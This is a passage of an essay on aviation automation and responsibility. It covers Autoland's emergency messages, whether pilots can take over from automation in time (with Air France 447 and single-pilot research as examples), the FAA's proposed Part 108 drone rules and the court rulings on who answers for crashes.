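In all three versions, Autoland could fly the same path to the same runway. If "semi-autonomous" means acting alone while a person can step in, it describes only the first two. A controller listening to the automated messages could not tell which version she was dealing with.

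### What the false message meant for controllers

Autoland broadcasts a fixed message that includes the words "pilot incapacitation", filling in the aircraft's position, the runway it has chosen and the time remaining. It uses the same words no matter what activated it. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority tells controllers to assume a medical emergency whenever they hear that Autoland is active.

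The error made little difference to most of what the controllers near Denver had to do. They kept other aircraft away, sent for rescue vehicles and expected the King Air to stop on the runway and block it. All of this was sensible while Autoland was flying, because it does not respond to controllers' instructions, whether or not the pilots are conscious. Although the message was wrong about the pilots' condition, it was still a good guide to how the aircraft would behave unless someone pressed the disconnect button.

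Whether controllers knew the pilots were awake could have mattered a great deal if something else had gone wrong. Suppose a fire engine had broken down on the runway with the King Air two miles away. Autoland would have continued and landed. A controller who knew the pilots were awake could have told them to take over and climb away. One who believed they were unconscious could only have tried to get the fire engine moved. Controllers might also have sent other aircraft close to the King Air's predicted path, and the pilots might then have cancelled Autoland and turned towards them.

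The pilots apparently tried to explain. When someone on board transmits during an Autoland flight, the system sends the call on the emergency frequency and holds back its own messages for at least 30 seconds afterwards. Barstad heard the pilot in the mask on that frequency. The recordings of the tower's frequency contain no human voice from the King Air, and the controller described it to another pilot as "nordo", meaning it had no working radio. The operator says the pilots attempted to communicate "within the constraints of the system", and the use of the emergency frequency may be one of the constraints it meant. The recordings don't show clearly whether anyone in the tower was also listening to the emergency frequency.

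Garmin could easily make the message more accurate by having Autoland announce that it is flying the aircraft, that it can't follow instructions and that the pilots' condition is unknown. But this might make rescuers slower to prepare for a heart attack or a stroke, which is a reason to keep the present wording as the default. Garmin could then add a button for pilots to report that they are conscious and monitoring, so controllers would know that somebody on board could still take over.

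## Whether a supervising pilot can take over in time

The King Air's pilots had a working disconnect button, but a button isn't enough to make someone a supervisor, because that person might press it too late. This suggests a more practical version of the argument against "semi-autonomous". Newman's supervisor has to be able to intervene, so a person who can't do so effectively is only observing, whatever her job title, and the machine is operating on its own.

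### Three times and a deadline

A supervisor can step in effectively if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available

A supervising pilot's time to take over runs from when the automation fails or begins to do the wrong thing until the last moment when the right action would still work. The problem may begin well before an alarm sounds, and the last chance to correct it may pass well before an impact.

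Suppose a faulty autopilot starts to lower the nose during an approach, and the pilot has ten seconds before the aircraft is too low to recover. If a warning sounds immediately, she might take one second to notice, four to understand and two to pull up. That makes seven, so she succeeds. Without a warning, she might not notice until she next checks her height, six seconds after the nose starts to drop. With the same controls, authority and skill, she now needs 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 seconds in total, which is too long.

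Whether a pilot can take over in time also depends on the event. A slow fuel leak may give the same pilot half an hour to respond, so on one flight she can be a supervisor for some faults but only an observer for others. The 737 MAX crews had switches that could disable MCAS, but these helped only if used early enough.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, thinks designers give supervisors a job that people do badly. In a conference talk, she said that "human operators are poor monitors" and cited a 1951 National Research Council report (Aerospace America, 2026). People find it hard to keep watching a display on which almost nothing goes wrong. Most automation can't detect that it is reaching its limits and alert the supervisors, so they have to spot the problem themselves. They often have incomplete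 information about what the system is doing, and their flying skills fade because they seldom use them.

Pritchett had made part of this case nine years earlier, in a talk summarised in *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017) by the Volpe Center, a US government research centre. She said that pilots fly by hand for only two to seven minutes on an average flight. Seven minutes is just over 1% of a ten-hour flight. She also argued that the tasks left to people become rarer and more difficult as the technology improves.

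The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". A designer who automates a process because its operators are unreliable still leaves them whatever tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person can, and takes more into account, the person can't check its decisions as fast as it makes them. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and so takes longer to notice a mistake.

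In Pritchett's account of the law, a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but she can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. This arrangement looks worse if she can't take authority back in time, because she has then given it away for that event but is still responsible for what happens.

Pritchett proposes designing the automation as a member of a team. It should announce what it is doing and why, ask for help before it reaches its limits, and explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp quickly. These measures would shorten the time a pilot needs to notice or understand a problem. She would also give machines more of the dull work, such as routine radio calls, and leave pilots more of the flying, which should help them act correctly. Like Yarsley, she takes "autonomy" to imply independence. She doubts that anyone should want it in an aircraft because,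 she said, nobody clears an aircraft for take-off with freedom to do anything.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. The times below come from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

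| Time (UTC) | Since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects and an alarm sounds. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:51 | 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The co-pilot who is flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
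| About 2:11:42 | 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat took over within moments. But the crew never understood the situation. None of the three pilots formally identified the stall, and neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

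The co-pilot therefore acted before he understood the situation, which reduced the time available. He raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. In less than a minute, it had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly normally. The crew had less time to recover than the four minutes and 23 seconds before impact. BEA judged that by about 2:12, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have regained control.

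Several features of the cockpit made the situation harder to understand:

- The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message on the warning screen made this clear.
- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and may have helped to drown it out.
- The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot in pointing the nose, disappeared and came back several times. When the stall warning began, it was directing the pilot to raise the nose, and BEA thinks it likely that he was influenced by it.
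- The stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

The flight director matters to the question of who was in charge because this part of the automation was still displaying guidance on where to point the aircraft after the autopilot had stopped flying it. The pilot had the controls and final authority, but he may have been following that guidance without checking it.

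The designers had assumed that a crew would respond to a stall warning within a few seconds. BEA notes that after initial training, a pilot is unlikely to encounter an approach to a stall more than a few times in a career. The co-pilots had no high-altitude, in-flight training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. This supports Pritchett's claim that automation leaves people with rare and difficult tasks. It is much weaker evidence that people monitor badly, because the autopilot's alarm alerted the crew that something had happened.

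Other crews had struggled to understand the same kind of failure. BEA compared accounts of 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and often distrusted the stall warning. But the earlier events known to the airline and Airbus had not led to large departures from the flight path. Some crews had begun by controlling the thrust and the angle of the nose. A pilot can do this without knowing what has failed, and it gives her more time to find out.

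### One pilot awake in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. The awake pilot would supervise the autopilot and need to be able to take over from it in time, and the sleeping pilot, as her fallback, would need to be able to take over from her in time.

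Airlines already do something similar for shorter periods. Under EASA's guidance, a pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and should then have 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone for periods of 120 to 150 minutes.

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested the idea in an A320 simulator. Pilots said they were bored throughout their time alone, and 80% of the crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

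When an engine caught fire in the simulator, crews who had just cut a rest period short performed no worse than the others. This is reassuring, but few pilots took part. The resting pilot was also already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, having woken less than three minutes earlier. The experiment therefore didn't measure how long a sleeping pilot takes to wake up, reach the controls and deal with a fire. Crews also reported that it was hard to work together again after one pilot had been asleep.

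Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, used an A350 simulator to study how pilots cope alone with system failures and other problems. A complex failure could give the pilot a high workload, although this varied widely between crews. Pilots considered a working autopilot essential for completing the recovery alone. In another scenario, a passenger fell ill, and pilots who called their colleague back early had less work to do than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

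*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines these experiments with surveys, interviews and earlier research. Its figures can be used to compare the time available with the time needed in two emergencies.

| Event | Time available | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The cabin loses pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet | 15 to 30 seconds before a person without oxygen can no longer act usefully | The sleeping pilot has to wake, realise what is wrong and put on a mask. It is unclear whether 15 seconds is enough |
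| The pilot who is awake collapses | As long as the automation can keep the aircraft safe | A colleague in the next seat would notice in about 90 seconds on average. The sleeping pilot must then wake, and may be groggy for up to 35 minutes |

With only one pilot in the cockpit, no colleague is there to notice if the pilot collapses. One proposal is for the cabin crew to check on the pilot regularly, perhaps every 15 minutes. If the pilot is equally likely to collapse at any moment, a collapse would go unnoticed for an average of seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a colleague present. Sensors could monitor the pilot continuously, but researchers found none that could detect every kind of incapacity as well as another person can.

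If everyone then waited until the second pilot was fully alert, the delay could exceed 40 minutes. The researchers doubt that pilots would wait that long in an emergency, and simulator participants had difficulty sticking to a fixed recovery period. Even so, a plan to let one person supervise an autopilot depends on the autopilot being able to fly safely for some time with no pilot fit to take over.

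A pilot flying alone may also need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, about as long as the proposed periods alone at the controls. A pilot who couldn't wait would leave the controls to a colleague who had only just woken up.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as having two pilots, which is a weaker claim than saying it is unsafe. They couldn't judge how well the manufacturers' planned systems would help because the manufacturers hadn't given them full details. According to AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), as of June 2025 EASA thought it would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going further.

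IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, cites the finding to argue against the proposal. It also claims that automation can't compensate for the missing pilot without compromising safety. The research doesn't establish that further claim, because it was based on present cockpit designs.

### Acubed's case for removing the fallback

If people are poor at taking over, designers can stop relying on them to do it. Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, took this approach with Vahana, its project to build a self-flying air taxi. Acubed's *Why Direct to Autonomy* describes two ways to develop such an aircraft. The first is to start with a safety pilot who can take over at any moment, and give the pilot less to do as the automation improves. The second is to aim for full autonomy from the beginning, but only on a few well-understood routes, and add more later.

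Acubed chose to leave out the safety pilot, partly because of research going back to 1948 on vigilance decrement, the decline in people's attention as they watch for something that rarely happens. Acubed gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian when its safety driver failed to stop it. Aircraft meet far fewer hazards than cars do, so a safety pilot would have even less to keep her alert than a safety driver. Leaving out the safety pilot also saves weight and money, and the designers don't have to work out how to hand over control.

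In Acubed's plan, operators on the ground would still review flight plans, oversee the flights and send the aircraft its flight path, while the aircraft would detect and avoid hazards. Yarsley would say that the aircraft wasn't autonomous, because a remote operator could redirect it. But the plan makes the takeover condition easier to meet, since the aircraft would deal with a bird or another drone a few seconds away and leave the operators with problems that usually allow more time, such as a closed landing site.

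However, designers won't foresee every urgent problem. Acubed cites the human-factors researcher Raja Parasuraman's point that no designer can foresee everything in a complex environment to argue against relying on people in rare situations. The same point counts against relying on the software. When something unforeseen happens, a pilot who may fail to take over could still be better than no pilot.

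Whether she is depends on how often she is needed. Let f be the chance that a flight meets a situation the automation can't handle, p the chance that the pilot then saves the aircraft, and e the chance that she causes an accident on a flight that would otherwise have been safe. A fallback pilot prevents more accidents than she causes if

f × p > e

Suppose she saves the aircraft only three times in ten and causes an accident once in a million flights. The table shows the results over 100 million flights.

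| Situations the automation can't handle | Accidents she prevents | Accidents she causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 100 |

In the first row, the pilot fails in 70% of emergencies and is still well worth having. In the second, the aircraft would be safer without her. Acubed's conclusion therefore can't rest only on people being bad at taking over. It also requires automation so reliable on the chosen routes that a pilot would hardly ever be needed. Keeping to a few simple routes is a sensible way to achieve this, but it doesn't show that the same design would be safe elsewhere.

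The two rows also leave out that p will probably fall as f does, because the pilot gets less practice when the automation fails less often. This supports Acubed's argument, since automation may make pilots worse at taking over before it is good enough to fly alone.

### The faults that pilots correct

Acubed's argument depends on an estimate of how often pilots save an aircraft. Accident records are a poor source for one because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented, as Pritchett pointed out in her 2026 talk. She said pilots are involved in every accident because they are on the aircraft trying to fix the problem. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails and the pilots can't resolve it.

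She contrasted this with the technical malfunctions that occur on about 20% of normal commercial flights, which pilots usually handle as part of routine work. Aerospace America attributes the figure only to operational data. If it is right, and each affected flight has one malfunction, a million flights would have 200,000 malfunctions. If one in 10,000 of these would destroy the aircraft without a pilot's help, there would be 20 potential accidents. If pilots prevented 19, the accident records would contain only the one they failed to prevent. Someone who read only those records would conclude that pilots never prevent such accidents, even though they prevented 95% of them.

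The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and the real number is what matters. Many malfunctions are presumably minor, and some would do no harm even if the pilots ignored them. The 20% figure shows that pilots do a lot of useful work on ordinary flights, but it doesn't measure how many crashes they prevent.

The evidence from normal flights also doesn't show how well pilots cope with sudden emergencies. A crew with a faulty fuel pump may have an hour to read the checklist and call the airline's engineers, while a crew with a stall warning may have a few seconds to respond. The evidence from normal flights is therefore compatible with the evidence from Air France 447. People can be good at solving unfamiliar problems but slow to understand them, and which matters more depends on how much time they have.

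Pritchett said airlines can dispatch nearly all their flights largely because "the pilots can take over for anything that fails". Designers who want to replace pilots would need to give the aircraft other ways to cope with those failures, or it would have to stay on the ground more often.

### When neither the pilot nor the machine is in charge

This evidence is about how quickly people notice, understand and act, so it doesn't show that "semi-autonomous" is a contradiction in terms. A contradiction would remain one even if pilots reacted instantly. If someone describes an aircraft as supervised but the supervisor is too slow to take over in time, the description is false without being contradictory.

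The evidence supports the claim that a job title alone can't make someone a supervisor. This is a problem for calling an aircraft semi-autonomous because "a person can step in". On the same flight, a pilot may be able to step in in time to deal with a slow fuel leak but not a sudden stall.

Air France 447 also casts doubt on the idea that a system is either in charge or supervised. After the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilots were moving the controls, but the BEA found that they did not control the flight path. They had final authority and were free to use it, but they didn't know what they needed to do. When a supervisor fails, it may be that neither the person nor the machine is in charge.

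The evidence gives designers reason to check whether a person would have time to act before counting her as a safeguard. The operator described earlier looks at each of ten drones for six seconds in every minute. If something goes wrong just after she looks away, she won't see it for 54 seconds. That is soon enough to deal with a battery that will run out in ten minutes, but too late for a drone that is ten seconds from a pylon, so the drone has to be able to avoid the pylon by itself.

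## Who answers for the flight

If that drone hits the pylon anyway, the electricity company will want somebody to pay for the repair, and the aviation authority will want an explanation. Investigators can read the drone's memory and engineers can correct its software, but nobody can fine it, suspend its licence or question it in court. A person or an organisation therefore has to be legally answerable for a flight, even if a machine did all the flying.

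Naming the responsible person before take-off gives her a reason to check the fuel and the weather, and to refuse if her employer wants her to leave with too little fuel or in bad weather. If a company could choose the responsible person after an accident, it might well choose somebody junior.

### What 14 CFR 91.3 joins together

In the United States, the main rule is 14 CFR 91.3, listed in the eCFR as *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. Under this federal regulation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. AOPA compares this power to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the other rules.

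The person with final authority decides what happens during the flight, and the person with responsibility has to account for it. It makes sense to give both to the same person, because it would be unfair to blame a captain for a flight that somebody else could direct, and risky to let somebody direct it without having to answer for the result. In a light aircraft with cables from the controls to the wings and tail, the pilot also has the physical means to use her authority.

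Automation can separate control of an aircraft from responsibility for it. Inagaki's proposed computer would decide whether to stop or take off near V1, but the captain would still be responsible for the flight. An Airbus captain is also responsible for the aircraft, even though its flight computers normally prevent her from banking past 67 degrees.

The Airbus limit doesn't necessarily conflict with 91.3. "Final authority" could mean authority over other people, so that no first officer or passenger can overrule the captain. On that reading, the bank limit is a property of the aircraft, like the maximum thrust of its engines, and the captain has final authority over what to do with the aircraft she has. This reading works well for a fixed limit that she knows about, but much less well for the original MCAS, which pilots hadn't been told about.

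US law didn't always make clear who was in charge of a flight, even before software complicated the question. Speciale and Venhuizen's *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* notes that the rules often don't address practical questions, such as who is in command when more than one pilot is in the cockpit. On scheduled airline flights, a dispatcher on the ground shares "joint responsibility" with the pilot in command, according to an FAA document in the Federal Register, but can't move the aircraft's controls. The law can therefore hold two people responsible for the same flight, including one who doesn't physically control it.

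### A drone rule without a pilot in command

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The rules would cover work such as parcel delivery, farming and surveying with drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, and no flight would have a pilot in command.

Under Part 107, the existing rules for small drones, a certificated remote pilot is in command of each flight. Someone without a certificate may fly only under that pilot's direct supervision, and the pilot must be able to take direct control immediately, according to the text reproduced by Rupprecht Law. This arrangement is close to Newman's idea of supervision.

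Part 108 would replace the remote pilot with a company and two kinds of staff. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight") describes an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The fact sheet lists both positions as required, but the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that operators would designate flight coordinators only "as needed".

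DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, explains that whether a drone needs a coordinator would depend on the manufacturer's operating instructions. If a manufacturer decided its drone could fly without one, and the FAA agreed, nobody would have to watch it. The table compares the proposal with existing arrangements, using the five parts of being in charge.

| | Airliner | Small drone under Part 107 | Parcel drone under the proposed Part 108 |
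|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the controls | A pilot or the autopilot | A person or the autopilot | Software |
| Deciding what to do next | Mostly the pilots | Mostly the remote pilot | Mostly software, following the company's plans |
| Final authority in law | The captain | The remote pilot in command | The operations supervisor |
| Supervising the flight | Both pilots | The remote pilot in command | A flight coordinator, if there is one |
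| Answering for the outcome | Primarily the captain, jointly with the dispatcher on scheduled flights | The remote pilot in command | Primarily the company |

The FAA's explanation of the proposal, as DroneXL quotes it, describes the operations supervisor in almost the same words that 91.3 uses for the pilot. The supervisor would be directly responsible for, and "the final authority" over, the safety and security of every drone the company flies. She would have this authority over a whole fleet without having to operate or watch any of it, while 91.3 gives a pilot authority over one aircraft, which the pilot is normally in.

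Suppose a company has 20 drones in the air, with two coordinators watching ten each, and one drone is heading for a crane. Its software may detect the crane and turn. If it doesn't, a coordinator may notice and send a new heading. The operations supervisor is in a meeting and finds out the next day. She has final authority over the drone throughout, in the sense that she could have grounded the fleet that morning or told the coordinators to avoid that street, but she has no control over whether the drone turns in time.

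The FAA proposes to bar coordinators from controlling aircraft manually with a stick, yoke, throttle, rudder pedals or hand-held joysticks. They could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to give simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. This is supervisory control, but coordinators, unlike airline pilots, could not choose to fly by hand.

### The FAA's reasons and the objections

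The FAA gives several reasons for this in the passages DroneXL quotes. It says the drone industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, partly because nobody on board can take control. It expects Part 108 drones to be heavier and more autonomous than most Part 107 drones, so it would reassign most of a pilot's functions to technology. Because systems would control the aircraft, it also wants to move some responsibilities from individuals to organisations, under what it calls a "corporate responsibility model".

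The last step makes sense because the company buys the drones, plans the routes, trains the staff and decides how many people to employ, all of which affect safety. An individual coordinator may control none of this. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the FAA would require a certificate for higher-risk work, and that companies flying under one would also need a formal safety management system and face more oversight.

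These reasons explain why a coordinator might not need a pilot's certificate, but they don't fully explain the ban on joysticks. A better argument for the ban is that a person who takes over can also cause accidents. Under the proposal, a coordinator would need only five hours' recent experience with the type of drone, and she might be watching several on a screen. With a joystick, she might crash a drone that would have recovered by itself. The ban and the light training requirement therefore help justify each other.

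The FAA received more than 3,000 comments on its proposed Part 108 rule. Industry groups and many operators argued that the rule excludes direct pilot control and so removes human intervention as a safeguard, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). They also warned that it would ground operations that depend on skilled pilots. Some of these pilots now fly drones beyond their own sight under Part 107 waivers, which the FAA proposes to stop issuing.

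The first complaint is partly overstated, because a coordinator could still send a drone higher or turn it away from a storm. She couldn't steady an unstable one, but people are often slow to rescue an aircraft they have only been watching. The complaint is much stronger for a pilot who steers a drone around a damaged bridge by hand. She is flying the whole time, so the evidence that people monitor automation badly is no reason to take away her manual control.

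A September 2025 article on DroneXL proposes keeping most of Part 108 but adding a separate category for such flights. A certificated remote pilot would be in command and always in the loop, flying low-risk missions by hand or along simple pre-programmed routes. This would keep one identifiable person responsible for each flight without forcing parcel companies to employ a pilot for every drone.

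Michelle Duquette, a former airline dispatcher, accepts the new positions in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* but wants the FAA to examine and certify the people in them, as it does dispatchers. The proposal would require them to be "familiar" with the airspace, which she considers too vague for people with operational control. A certificate would also give coordinators some protection. If a manager told them to launch in dangerous weather, they could point to their own duty to the regulator and the certificate they might lose.

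Duquette also objects that the FAA doesn't define "adequate communications coverage". She suggests a measurable standard, such as a link that is available more than 99% of the time with a delay of no more than 250 milliseconds. Even at 99%, a coordinator could be without a link for 36 seconds in an hour. Nobody could fairly blame the coordinator for failing to intervene during those seconds, but someone might have to explain why the drone couldn't fly safely without her.

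Another gap in the corporate model is that the manufacturer would decide whether a drone needs a coordinator and how many drones one coordinator can watch, but the operating company would be primarily responsible for the flights. If the manufacturer were too optimistic, the company could follow its instructions exactly and still have to answer for a crash. The company might then try to recover its losses from the manufacturer, but that wouldn't put anyone at the controls who could have prevented the crash.

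The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A White House office has been reviewing it since 10 July. When the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, the US Department of Transportation's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* asked for comments on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves electronically visible, but not on manual control. The final rule may still differ from the proposal on any of these points.

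### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator is blamed for the failure of an automated system that they had little real control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

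We can test Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone by asking how much the operator could have done, and whether the operator took blame that belonged to someone else. An operator who ignores an obvious warning for ten minutes isn't in a moral crumple zone just because a computer was involved.

The right-of-way rules proposed in Part 108 could create such a zone for people who have nothing to do with the drone. In some airspace, a pilot whose aircraft doesn't broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone. The FAA would also prohibit drones from broadcasting their positions on the system that many crewed aircraft use. Pilots' and agricultural aviation groups told the FAA that under these rules pilots would be unable to detect drones electronically, while the drones might detect only some of the aircraft around them.

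Suppose a crop-spraying pilot collides with a small grey drone against a grey sky. She would have broken the rule by failing to give way, even if she had no realistic chance of seeing the drone. Its owner could fairly point out that the drone would have had to yield if she had fitted a transmitter, so she had some control before the flight. But during the flight, she would be the person expected to avoid a drone she couldn't see.

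### Air France 447 in court

Air France 447 is a harder test of Elish's idea because the crew had working controls when the aircraft stalled. Air France and Airbus have consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. The criminal case against them has gone both ways:

- In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. According to Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, the acquittal covered only the criminal charges and not civil liability.
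- Prosecutors had asked that court to drop the charges, but they then appealed against the acquittal, and in November 2025 they asked for convictions.
- On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, just under €1,000 for each of the 228 people who died. Both companies planned to appeal, according to *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026).

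The two courts disagreed mainly about whether the companies' mistakes caused the crash, since the pilots' own actions came in between. If the co-pilot's mistake was free and unpredictable, it caused the crash, and the companies' earlier mistakes were only background. But if poor training and a confusing cockpit made such a mistake likely, the companies' failures led to the crash through his action. The presiding appeal judge, Sylvie Madec, took the second view. She called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and criticised the lower court for overlooking "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

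At the appeal, prosecutors argued that Airbus underestimated how serious the equipment failures were and didn't give airlines the information they needed, and that Air France didn't train its crews adequately. Both sides can cite earlier flights that had the same kind of failure. The companies can argue that the failure was survivable, because the incidents they knew about had not led to large departures from the flight path. The victims' families can reply that those incidents were a warning the companies should have acted on.

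The appeal court held the companies criminally responsible instead of the crew, the opposite of what Elish's idea would lead one to expect. But the ruling took nearly 17 years, and for most of that time the companies were free to blame pilots who couldn't defend themselves. The case is also an imperfect test because all three pilots died, so the court could convict only the companies or nobody. If a co-pilot had survived and been put on trial, the companies might have found it easier to persuade a court that he was at fault.

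Four months later, another Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in the Sahel, which killed all 116 people on board. It imposed the same fine of €225,000, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). Two convictions in one country don't establish a trend, but they show that courts can hold a company criminally responsible for a crash even when the pilots are dead.

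### In defence of holding the crew responsible

Air France and Airbus had an interest in blaming the pilots, but there are also impartial reasons to hold crews responsible. The co-pilot was a professional with working controls, and no machine forced him to raise the nose to 11 degrees. The chain of causes the appeal court described helps explain why he did it, but nearly everything people do has causes. If a cause were always an excuse, Air France's managers could use the same defence, since their decisions presumably had causes too, such as budgets, bosses and incomplete information.

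Holding the crew responsible also doesn't require excusing the companies. One party's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's, so a captain and a dispatcher can both be fully responsible for the same flight. The court could therefore have convicted both companies without describing them as *solely* responsible. A causal chain that runs through the pilots' actions seems to fit shared responsibility at least as well as sole responsibility.

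A third reason is that responsibility makes people careful, but this argument is weaker than it seems for an airline crew. The pilots of Air France 447 were already risking their own lives, so the threat of prosecution would have given them very little extra reason to avoid a crash. Nor could it have prepared them for a high-altitude failure they had never practised. Fear of blame has more effect on the ground, where captains can refuse to fly with a tired colleague or in an aircraft they doubt is safe.

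The argument is stronger for a flight coordinator, who is physically safe whatever happens to her drone. The FAA's proposal to drop the individual certificate for people who aren't on board is therefore slightly odd. The risk that the company will lose its permit may take the certificate's place, but only if managers pass some of their concern on to the staff watching the screens.

A pilot's duty before and during a flight is different from the blame she deserves afterwards. A captain can have a duty to keep the whole flight safe, including the parts the automation flies. As Pritchett says, she can delegate authority to the automation but not that responsibility. If something goes wrong, investigators can ask what a pilot with her training and information could have done in the time available. If she had ten seconds and needed twelve, she should have to explain what happened, but she shouldn't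 be punished for failing to act in time.

On this approach, the crew of Air France 447 would be most to blame for the first minute, when holding a steady nose angle and thrust would probably have kept the aircraft flying. How much blame the co-pilot deserves depends on whether ordinary training had prepared him to do this, and his employer was responsible for that training. The captain returned nearly three minutes before the impact, when the aircraft was already deep in a stall. BEA thought that after about the first 20 seconds of that time, only a very determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered. He had less chance to prevent the crash than the co-pilots had in the first minute, so it would be harsh to blame him as much.

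### The last word without the blame

A machine can therefore make the final decision while people are responsible for the result, and this does not make the machine a legal person. A captain might be responsible for a take-off that Inagaki's computer had stopped, and the operator of a heavy balloon is responsible for where it comes down, even though the wind determined its route.

Neither Yarsley's definition of autonomy nor Newman's depends on who pays for damage. Newman even expects the user to accept liability when she stops watching, so on his account human responsibility is part of granting autonomy. This weakens the argument that no aircraft can be autonomous as long as a person is legally responsible for it.

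A Part 108 drone without a flight coordinator could come close to this. Its software would move the controls and make the decisions with nobody watching. The company would still have to answer for the flight and report any damage above $500. It would also have to keep a record of the staff assigned to the flight, but that record might name only a supervisor who never saw the drone fly.
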